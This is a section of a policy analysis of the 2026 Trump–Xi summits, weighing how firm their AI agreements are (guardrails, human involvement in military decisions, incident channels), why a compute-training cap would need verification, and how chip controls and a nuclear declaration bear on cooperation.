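After the Shenzhen meeting, headlines reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC. Trump said of himself and Xi, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and added that they hadn't discussed a definition. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports Trump's statement that both men thought guardrails were good.

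The official Chinese account doesn't use Trump's phrase "minimum guardrails." According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with what Trump told NBC, but it is Xi's proposal, not a joint decision. The phrase is therefore Trump's description of a shared opinion and creates no obligations.

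It does mark a change in Trump's tone, because in September he had written "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But the change was limited. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

### Humans in military decisions

The other outcome reported from Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes several versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, nobody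 should launch a major operation without a human involved.

A rule about any military decision could require changes to existing weapons, because a ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A rule about launching major operations would probably change little, because few leaders want software to start a war without them. Even then, "involved" could describe a general who studies the plan for a day or an officer who approves it after a glance. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

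Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions, but Xi's general call for human control would cover them, so the omission doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts. The 2026 understanding covers many more decisions, but the record of what each side accepted is much weaker.

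Taken together, the outcomes of the two summits look like this:

| Outcome | Record of it | Who must act | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both official texts | Officials who must meet | By attending |
| Incident channel | Both official texts | Companies and governments that learn of incidents | Test calls, and comparison with incidents that become public |
| Memorandum on military crises | China's account gives the detail | The two militaries | The signed text and test calls |
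| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent's account | Political leaders and commanders | Published procedures, but no reliable check |
| "Guardrails" | Trump's account | Nobody yet | Nothing to check until someone defines them |

### Why a limit on training needs more

A government can accept most of these promises without trusting its rival, because it would lose little if the rival broke them. Suppose a state gains B from an agreement if its rival complies, and loses L if the rival secretly doesn't. If the chance of a secret breach is q, signing is worthwhile when

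(1 − q)B > qL, or q < B/(B + L).

For the incident channel, the loss from a breach (L) is small. If a government doesn't receive a warning it should have, it is roughly as well off as it would have been without the channel, unless it had come to rely on the channel. If L is a tenth of the benefit from compliance (B), signing makes sense as long as the chance of a breach is below about 91 percent.

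A limit on training is different because a state that keeps it slows down, while a rival that cheats may gain a decisive lead. If L is nine times B, the chance of a secret breach has to be below 10 percent. These values are illustrative, but they show that a government would need much more confidence, which friendly meetings can't provide. As calculated earlier, 50,000 uncounted chips could train a frontier model in about three months, and the other side might notice nothing until the model appeared. Each government would have to know where its rival's chips were and what they were being used for, and separate supply chains make both harder to learn.

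The military understanding fits this pattern less well. In a war, a country whose machines could act without approval might gain a lot over one that kept its promise, so L could be large. The presidents could probably agree anyway because the promise is vague and, in peacetime, both want to control their own forces. Inspecting chips wouldn't help much, because the same chips can run a system that waits for a commander and one that doesn't. Counting the chips in a command centre also wouldn't show how carefully the commander had considered a decision.

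American and Chinese specialists could still use the AI dialogue to prepare for a limit on training. Without entering each other's data centres, they could agree on what counts as an AI chip, how to compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, and which records a developer should keep. But the September texts provide only for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so this work would depend on what the officials chose to discuss.

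### New chip controls three days before Shenzhen

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented computing power abroad. It took effect three days later, the day the presidents met. China had already proposed controls on its own AI exports in October.

The timing was awkward because looser American chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The United States had also just signed a supply-chain declaration with nine partners. A reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the summit. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (China News Service, 2026).

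The summit went ahead, which supports the view that limited cooperation can survive a contest over hardware. China doesn't always keep cooperation separate from other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 it kept talking, and Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) reported that its foreign ministry said on 28 September it was ready to continue the AI dialogue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability outlast the goodwill between two leaders.

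A less flattering explanation is that the talks survived because they avoided anything that would restrain either side. Bessent came close to saying this himself. He said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. He also welcomed the new limits on remote access, and said China was trying to build its own chip stack but was probably many years behind.

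If a lead is the best defence, an equal cap on training looks to Washington like giving it up. Beijing would find a cap that preserved the American lead just as hard to accept. In the race models, a leader can use its advantage to take more precautions, but Bessent described the lead as protection against Chinese AI, not as time to make American AI safer.

A declaration on nuclear weapons the same day is a close parallel. After meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared that a nuclear war could not be won and should never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Reuters reports that they announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the others'. It could object to a cap on AI compute for the same reason.

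The parallel also shows that governments can reject a limit for reasons other than a lack of verification. The United States and Russia have decades of experience inspecting nuclear weapons, far more than anyone has with AI chips, and China still won't join a limit. In AI, the current US administration opposes strict regulation whether or not anyone can verify it. Trump would probably have rejected a limit on training in September even if one factory had made every AI chip in the world. Separate hardware would be a bigger obstacle if both governments wanted a limit and had to decide whether to trust each other to keep it.

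The 2026 agreements are therefore better evidence of what the two governments can do easily than of how far rivals can cooperate. A working channel would still give each side people to call during a crisis, and the same people could later help negotiate something harder. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, makes a similar case for starting with farm trade, which is much easier to settle than AI or chips, because easy agreements can build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). AI agreements can build trust only if the governments are seen keeping them, and it is a poor start if the dialogue promised for November didn't meet.

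Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because the tariff truce ends on 10 January 2027 and they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Putting the understanding on military decisions into a text that both governments publish would take little time and would show whether Xi accepts Bessent's version.
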